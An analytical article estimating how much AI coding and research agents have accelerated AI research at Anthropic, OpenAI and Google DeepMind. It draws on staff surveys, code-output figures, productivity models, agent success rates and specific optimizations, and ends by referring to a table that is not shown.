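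Another reply is that even if individual answers are accurate, they need not add up to a fourfold gain for the company, because its slowest step still limits its pace. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) identify human attention as one such limit, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A company can move people to the slow step, though, so that step may limit progress less after a year than in the first month.

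The poll also compared Mythos Preview with no AI at all, so the reported gain includes benefits that earlier models had already provided. Even if a fourfold gain were real, progress would not have jumped by that much when Mythos Preview arrived.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is more consistent with a large gain in carrying out research tasks than with a fourfold gain across a researcher's whole job. However, Anthropic checked only contributions that staff had claimed, so it could have missed others that nobody had noticed.

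### Known biases

The best-documented bias is in how people perceive their own speedup. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce an uplift of 2 in the later surveys to 1.3, and an uplift of 4 to 2.7. But nobody has shown that the error stays the same with much better tools and more practice, so these figures only illustrate how much the bias could matter.

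Enthusiasm for AI can inflate the answers. People who like AI tools may be more willing to fill in a survey about them. In METR's survey, those who used AI more reported larger gains, but this alone does not prove exaggeration, since people may use AI more because it helps them more. Anthropic's staff have a further reason for optimism because they are judging their own company's product.

Survey questions about productivity also leave respondents to decide what "productivity" means. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, used for a 2025 staff study, asked how Claude affected their productivity and offered answers such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. Someone who now writes twice as many tests could choose a high band for the extra tests, or a low one because the project is no further along. Redwood would prefer to question employees who understand the different meanings of uplift,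 even if they are not a representative sample. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge gains across a team with less bias than the people doing the work.

These surveys lack a comparison group, and better wording would not fix that. Everyone surveyed has AI and has to guess what the same month would have been like without it. METR suggests asking people what they would accept to give up AI tools for a month, then actually removing the tools from some of them. People would answer more seriously because they would have something to lose by exaggerating. METR also wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

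Individual estimates can also err in the opposite direction by missing gains from reorganizing a team or from research that agents carry out on their own. As companies handed more whole projects to agents, these estimates would capture less of AI's contribution.

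## What does eight times as much code at Anthropic show?

Anthropic has also published figures from its code records, which don't require anyone to imagine working without AI. One is Claude's share of merged code, which is more than 80%. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure amounts of code, so to estimate the gain in research we also need to know how useful the extra code is and how much of a researcher's job is coding.

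### What Anthropic counted

The 80% is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software that generates code. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

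Claude can write a high share of the code without any increase in total output. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but the total hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, the share is also 80%, but the total is five times as high. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a similar objection, though it accepts that the share of merged lines has some predictive value. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader replied that good organizations hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge, and that a gain of less than four times would be surprising.

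Anthropic's other figure does measure output, as the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day. This number stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It reached about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's true share is well above 80%. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. People are unlikely to be typing more code than they did then, so much of that 20% probably comes from Claude or automatic generation.

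The eightfold figure is an average, although Anthropic refers to the "typical engineer". Kwa, whose analysis of researcher uplift starts from this figure, notes that it divides all the code by the number of people who merged any code in the previous twelve months. A few people who run many agents could therefore account for much of the rise.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. Its staff don't all agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

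Programmers have long distrusted line counts. One comment on the economist Brad DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* mocks Anthropic for not using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that gives the same result. By that measure, a program twice as long as necessary counts no more than the short version. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that line counts can sometimes make sense with agents. Before agents, 200 lines of working production code was an extremely good day, and 50 or 60 was usual. An eightfold rise is far more than people could have managed by typing faster, so something real has changed, but the count alone doesn't show how much more useful the output is.

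### From code to research output

Kwa tried to work out the researcher uplift that eight times as much code implies. The simplest version assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that a new line is as useful as an old one. Kwa combines code with all other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

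research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. In this formula, people keep dividing their time as they did before, so other work stays the same while code rises eightfold. The researcher uplift is then

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The gain in research is much smaller than the gain in code because extra code adds less and less when the thinking and experiments around it don't grow too.

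Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa's general formula lets it vary. If σ is the elasticity and g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, the researcher uplift U is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Anthropic published the increase in total code, M, but not g. The two differ because people may spend more or less time coding once it becomes faster. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

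M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M set to 8 and β to 0.5, each value of σ gives one value of g and one of U.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects almost cancel. When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less of their time coding, and coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. When the elasticity is high, extra code is more valuable, so researchers spend more of their time coding and a smaller speedup is enough.

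This stability depends on the increase in code being close to eightfold. Kwa shows that the effect of small changes in elasticity disappears when M is e², or about 7.4. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of about 3.5 with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 8.5 with an elasticity of 2. The method therefore becomes less informative if code output keeps growing.

Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they require such extreme speedups. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) provides a rough check. Its estimates for METR's own staff range from 1.5 to 13, which would include a coding speedup of 8 but not one of 23. However, the staff were using earlier models than Anthropic had by the second quarter.

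The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data is harder to reconcile with Kwa's model, though it concerns a somewhat different pair of inputs. Under Kwa's formulas, that value would mean coding had become about 270 times faster and took up only about 35 minutes of a forty-hour week. With an elasticity of zero, useful code could at most double, not grow eightfold, because it could grow only as fast as other work, and even instant coding would only double the time for that work. So either code substitutes for other work more easily at Anthropic than in ordinary software projects, or much of the new code is less useful than the old.

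### Testing the estimate

Kwa set the share of time spent coding at half because that was roughly the median answer when people were asked what share was reasonable. The result depends heavily on this choice. The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to four shares, first with eight times as much code and then with 4.4 times, a figure that allows for AI code being longer than human code.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 4.4 times the code |
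|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| 40% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 |
| 60% | 3.48 | 2.42 |

If researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI, the uplift is below 2 even without correction. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI and how they spend it now.

The correction for length comes from METR's 2025 trial. Ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests were about 1.83 times as long when they could use it. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4. Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate "sketchy", and its confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. If researchers spend half their time coding, the low and high ends of that interval give uplifts of about 2.6 and 1.8 respectively.

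Kwa doubts that wordier code inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two. By late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code. Output then more than tripled, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models' code is not much wordier than that of the models they replaced. However, researchers who produce code faster may stop reading it closely and let it grow longer.

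AI probably also speeds up some kinds of coding much more than others. A script that draws a chart is easy to give to an agent, while a mistake in the code that trains a large model can waste a lot of computing power. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on the rest. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes coding must become 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster to produce eight times as many lines, which gives an uplift of 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took 30% to 90% of coding time, which gives uplifts of 2.33 to 2.66. Adding the correction for length reduces this range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

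These corrections still don't account for code that works well but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The formulas partly allow for such code by valuing each extra line less than the one before, but people may produce more of it than the formulas predict. Kwa tries to set a minimum value for it. Most METR staff get a speedup of less than 25 on such code and still find it worth doing, so code that would take an hour to write by hand should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would take an hour. With a minimum this low, the estimate could still fall a long way.

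Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, gives these problems more weight. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. In Kwa's simplest formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush also questions which group of people the figure covers. The count includes both product and research code. If most of the growth is in Anthropic's apps, it could raise the company's revenue but do little for its next model.

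Kwa also has to assume that people divide their time well. Kwa infers the value of code from how much of it people choose to produce, and this inference fails if they write code because agents are convenient or fun to use. The developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa suspects that people now spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

The two studies that tracked work from code to finished software suggest how wrong the inference could be. Kwa's simplest formula would convert the 17.3-fold rise in lines of code that Demirer and colleagues found into an uplift of about 4.2, but software releases rose only 1.3-fold. It would convert Chen and Stratton's 1.30-fold rise in code into an uplift of 1.14, but completed tasks did not rise significantly. However, a count of releases or tasks can miss improvements in what each one contains, and these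 developers may have spent a different share of their time coding.

The formula roughly matches Anthropic's staff survey from late 2025 but not the one from March 2026. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the 132 engineers Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 described a productivity gain of 50%. Code output in the last quarter of that year was 2.5 times the old level, which by the formula puts productivity at about 1.6 times the old level. For the first quarter of 2026, the formula gives 2.4 times, well below the fourfold gain that research staff reported in March. Either the staff overestimated the gain or AI was helping with much more than code.

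If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times faster, the uplift in the simplest version of Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa puts the uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above 2. The evidence from GitHub and other companies makes similar estimates based on line counts look generous, and an uplift somewhat below 2 seems at least as defensible. The overall research speedup would be smaller still, because computing power is limited.

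### Review and the bottlenecks after it

When AI writes code faster than people can read it, reading becomes the slow step. Suppose an engineer used to spend three hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes. At the same pace, eight times as much code would take 24 hours to review, more than half of a 40-hour week.

Anthropic ran into this problem once most of its developers were running several agents at a time. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the team could then move only as fast as people could review code. Several agents now review each pull request, and each agent looks for a narrow set of problems. People still review regulated or critical code and check a sample of the changes that agents approve.

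As the company came to trust the agents' findings, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had got past earlier checks, so catching a third of them would be an improvement. But the estimate doesn't cover bugs that a human reviewer would catch and an agent would miss, which matter more when agents replace human reviewers. Anthropic has since begun selling a similar service. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes agents that review, fix and approve pull requests under rules the customer's team sets.

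By October, Anthropic was describing a different bottleneck, the infrastructure it had built for human programmers (*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2026). This included source control, the system that stores code and combines everyone's changes. The automated tests that check each change were also under strain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of test jobs rose 25-fold in six months.

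Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and reported merging more than 30,000 a day as of September, but the September figure appears to be a peak. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9.

Part of the rise may also come from a change in what Anthropic counted. Between late May and mid-July, its engineers moved from ordinary pull requests to change requests in a new review system, where they may have split their work into smaller pieces. But the daily number of changes more than doubled again between mid-July and early September, after the move was almost complete. Anthropic has not said how many lines these changes contained or how many people made them, so the counts can't be used to update the eightfold figure.

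### Evidence from finished work

Finished projects are better evidence of useful output than lines or merges. To relieve the bottleneck, seven people at Anthropic built a new source control system called Scion, along with a review tool and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the company to them in five months. Checking out code for tests and research jobs now takes seconds instead of minutes, and the system freed 25% of the processor capacity used for testing. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) compares this with a similar project at Google, which took a larger team more than four years, but notes that Google's task was harder.

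The comparison also leaves out how much Anthropic could learn from earlier systems. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer points to critics who argue that Scion borrows heavily from Mononoke, Meta's source control system. Two days after publishing its account, Anthropic added more detail about the projects that had pioneered many of its techniques. Following a known design is much quicker than inventing one, with or without AI. Still, five months is very fast for building the system, testing it and moving a large company to it while the volume of code was growing.

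Other examples also have measurable results. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says that work like this would not otherwise have happened, so the four years measure the size of the job, not time saved. *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic made claude.ai about three times faster in a two-week sprint, with no reported need to undo any of the changes.

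Anthropic chose to publish these successes, and most of them improved products or infrastructure. Scion could help research directly by making experiments quicker to start, but a faster chat service does little to produce a better model.

In September, Anthropic introduced a measure that covers AI research and development more broadly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Claude led about 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that this figure is for August and that the share was below 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it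 entirely on its own.

To build the measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The measure is broader than a count of code because it includes other research work, but it relies on Claude to judge Claude's contribution. Like the share of code, it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

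## How much research work do AI agents do at OpenAI?

In two reports dated September 6 and November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents succeed. By October, agents working without human help were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over and still make most of the decisions about what to study.

### The automated research intern

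In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached this goal.

Someone still has to define the task. In the earlier example of filtering the training text, the intern could build the filter, train the two small models and report the scores, but a researcher would decide whether the question was worth asking and what to do with the answer.

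OpenAI's definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system may have, so the claim is hard to test. A system could meet the definition and still fail at most tasks that take several days. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too, but it shows that a system can reach the milestone while still needing a lot of supervision.

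OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would still work under human supervision as it advanced deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

### Agent hours and spending

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

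Agent hours measure effort, and OpenAI's November report lists agent use among the inputs to research. The count includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts. If an agent starts four subagents and each spends two hours on a wrong lead, they add eight hours to the count and achieve nothing, while an agent that finds a bug in an hour adds only one. A faster model could also do the same work in fewer hours, which would lower the count even though the agents had become more useful.

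Spending has risen even faster than running time. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, those figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures are based on customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. OpenAI says the increase can also reflect a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their software behave. Willison guesses that the summer's jump happened because researchers got early access to a later version of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models.

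The large gap between the median and the 90th percentile also suggests that a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the total. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the heaviest users may not be the people who design new models.

OpenAI's earlier study, *How agents are transforming work*, found that median use of agents in the research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. This is good evidence that researchers changed how they work, but not that they produced 56 times as much research.

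### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI estimated success rates with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether other agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need for each. In September, it reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July across several of these groups.

The November report used an updated method, so its figures should not be combined with September's to form a single trend. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

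| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated these durations rather than timing people on the same tasks. When METR analyzed transcripts from its own staff, a model usually gave higher estimates of human time than the staff did. If OpenAI's estimates are also too high, some "four-hour" tasks would take a person only two hours, and the agents would be less capable than the table suggests.

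An AI judge can also be too lenient. The maintainers in METR's code review study would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed automated tests, and a judge that relied on such tests would have counted those as successes. An AI judge could miss a mistake in an experiment's analysis if the final report looked convincing.

The September charts also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier finds 40 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 40 uncertain outcomes. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The error could be large for research, where it may take weeks to learn whether an idea works, and small for fixing a broken script, which either runs afterwards or doesn't.

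Human help also makes a large difference. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeed at 60 of 100 such tasks and people step in on 35 of those 60, the success rate is 60%, but agents complete only 25% of the tasks unaided. The September rate is closer to what a researcher gets from working with an agent, while the November rate is closer to how much research could go on without a person. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, for example when a researcher changed their mind about what they wanted, so the unaided rate could understate what agents can do.

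### Better agents or different tasks?

The rise from 23% to 46% could be due to better agents, researchers choosing more suitable tasks, or both. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't isolate the change in the agents' ability.

The choice of tasks could greatly affect the average success rate because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If one-fifth of a researcher's tasks were monitoring and four-fifths were serving code, the average success rate would be 36%. If the split became even, the average would rise to 52% even if the agents did not improve.

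OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases, and found that monitoring was one of the categories that had grown notably since January. However, it also found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. The November figures partly correct for this second change by comparing tasks of similar estimated length, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty. Agents very probably improved between March and October, though it is unclear by how much.

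OpenAI could separate the two explanations by saving several hundred past requests, along with the code and data as they were at the time, and giving them to each new agent. Because the tasks would stay the same, a rise in success would have to come from the agents, though the tasks would slowly become less typical of what researchers need.

### How reliable are agents on real research?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that agents are far less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that the best models available on September 1 have a benchmark time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for real tasks inside OpenAI. When Naam compares the same models in both settings, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times as long.

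A rough calculation from the November figures gives a similar result. METR finds time horizons by fitting a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. If we treat the two groups in the table as three-hour and six-hour tasks, a curve of this kind gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 54 minutes | About 2.4 hours |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

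The 80% figures are very uncertain because they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. But they suggest that agents became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam likewise finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Unlike benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and are known to be possible, researchers' requests can be vague, depend on unwritten knowledge, or have no solution. Naam acknowledges that critics have raised this last point, and it matters a lot at high success rates. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% even on the easiest mix of tasks, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however good it was. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible requests, so it is probably the better guide to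 how quickly agents are improving.

An agent that fails half the time can still save its user time if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand. They instead spend 15 minutes instructing an agent and 15 minutes checking its work, and do the task themselves if the agent fails. At the March success rate of 23%, they spend 2.8 hours on average, a time speedup of only 1.07x. At the October rate of 46%, they spend 2.1 hours, a speedup of about 1.4x. The speedup would be about 2.7x at the 79% rate for monitoring and about 1.1x at the 25% rate for serving code.

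This example assumes that failed attempts are worthless, but a researcher can often rescue one with a hint, which would increase the gain. It also assumes that 15 minutes is enough to find every failure. If checking took an hour and a half, the speedup at 46% would disappear, so the gain depends on both how reliable the agents are and how long it takes to check their work.

### More experiments and fewer requests for help

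Research teams learn mainly from experiments, so the number they run is a better measure of research progress than agent hours. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began keeping records in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI points out that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. A team with three times as many chips can run three times as many experiments of the same size, even if its agents contribute nothing. Mink notes in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI's report has no comparison group to separate the effect of the agents from that of the added computing power. A count of experiments also doesn't measure their quality. If agents helped researchers design one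 good experiment to replace five poor ones, progress would speed up while the count fell.

Events in August suggest that many of OpenAI's researchers were short of chips. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because early evidence suggested they might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59%. Work on other models expanded by 17% and took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments to run, so extra chips would probably have helped them more than writing the code for more experiments. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, though, and one week under unusual restrictions is limited evidence about normal conditions.

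Researchers have also been asking each other for technical help less often. OpenAI found that posts had declined in one of its main support channels, and it knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

This evidence doesn't rely on an AI judge or on researchers' estimates of their own speed. Researchers could still ask people for help but did so less often, which suggests that agents were solving many of their problems. This probably saves time for both the researcher and the colleague who would have answered. Better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also explain the change, and OpenAI hasn't reported how many hours anyone saved.

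### Who has the ideas?

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. This fits OpenAI's account that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent might write 10,000 words of code for an experiment, then save a month of work by persuading a researcher in one sentence to abandon it. That sentence would barely affect the planning share.

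The November report included interviews about where ideas had come from. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is accurate, agents had begun to help design new models as well as test them. The pretraining claim is of particular interest because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. But "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing an original method to running an analysis that led a person to the insight.

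The same interviewees criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor output. These complaints suggest people still had to spend time sorting good ideas from bad. But one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### What the agents are worth to researchers

OpenAI does not treat any of its activity measures as an estimate of its overall research speedup. In September, it wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It said that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to connect to research progress, and that success rates may be more useful but are hard to validate. It concluded that the evidence fits many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". In November,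 it still described people as "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Some of the extra effort also goes into work that may not make models more capable. Between January and September, the estimated workweeks spent on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes this partly to new hires and to staff moving into safety work, including after a security incident in July.

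A survey in the November report comes closest to putting a value on the agents. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

We can turn both answers into a rough researcher uplift. If 60% of a team with agents is as useful as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's effective output by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Under Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic progress, agents would make up for losing 30% of the compute if the uplift were about 1.34.

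These figures rest on a hypothetical choice, which respondents may have misjudged as badly as METR's developers misjudged their speed. Respondents may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues, or have imagined using older agents instead of none. Either would make the calculated uplift too low. Under Redwood's assumptions about the rest of AI development, uplifts of 1.34 and 1.67 would give overall research speedups of about 1.12 and 1.22. These are close to Amodei's February estimate of 1.15 to 1.2 for Anthropic, even though OpenAI's researchers were using much newer agents.

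## What have AI systems contributed to building better AI?

Companies have also described specific improvements that AI systems made to their training software, chips and data centres. These reports are useful because success rates and surveys don't show what the agents' work adds to a finished model. Some of the reports measure the gain, for example in training time, so we can estimate how much it matters.

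### How AlphaEvolve improves code

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, that searches for better versions of a program. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person first supplies instructions, a program to start from, and an evaluator, which is software that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

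1. It picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models write changes to the code. A fast model tries many ideas, and a more powerful one adds more considered suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new version, checks that it works and scores it.
4. The best versions go into the database, where later prompts can build on them.

A search that kept only the highest-scoring program could get stuck, because a slower program sometimes contains an idea that later leads to a much faster one. AlphaEvolve therefore balances high scores against variety among the programs it keeps, for example in their length and complexity.

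Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. The system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This gave a 23% speedup to one of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip, and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Training time fell by much less than the kernel's own running time because the kernel was only a small part of training, an example of Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs about 19% less time, so this one must have taken up about 5% of Gemini's training time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%.

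AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google's engineers might eventually have found some of these improvements without it, in which case AI delivered them sooner. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

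A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it had also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The company also lists synthetic data generation among AlphaEvolve's uses, but gives no figure for how much the chip design or data work helped, so their effect on AI progress is unknown. A better circuit takes a long time to reach data centres but then benefits every chip of that design.

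Some of Google's customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its molecular models about four times faster to train and run. A likely reason is that these companies' code had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's specialists had already worked on.

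### GPT-5.6 Sol and its draft model

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) described an AI model that had run a training process itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, works alongside a smaller "draft model" when it answers users. A language model normally needs a full pass through its network to generate each token (a word or part of a word). In speculative decoding, the draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves time, so a better draft model makes the system more efficient.

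GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also launched and monitored the training, and intervened without human help when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The project covered most phases of AI research, from designing experiments to acting on their results. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long the same gain would have taken its engineers.

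GPT-5.6 Sol also rewrote many of the kernels that OpenAI uses to run its models. These rewrites, together with GPT-5.6 Sol's other kernel work, cut the cost of serving users by 20%. OpenAI invested in tools to check that the new kernels were correct, since a fast kernel with a subtle error could make a model's answers worse.

These gains are in running finished models, not in training new ones. They can still help research, because a model generates an enormous number of attempts during reinforcement learning, and more efficient generation reduces the computing power this takes. A company that needs fewer chips to serve its users can also give the spare ones to researchers. However, OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so users may get most of the benefit.

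### How much these gains could matter

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites an estimate that the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about a 2.55-fold improvement per year, if spread evenly. At this pace, the 1% cut in training time is worth about four days of progress. To double the pace, AI systems would have to find about 93 such gains every year, on top of everything people found.

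Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve users and half for research. If serving gains let it meet the same demand with 20% fewer chips, it can move a tenth of all its chips to research, which then has 20% more computing power. Under Redwood Research's formula, algorithms would improve about 9% faster. The table applies the same reasoning to the other gains.

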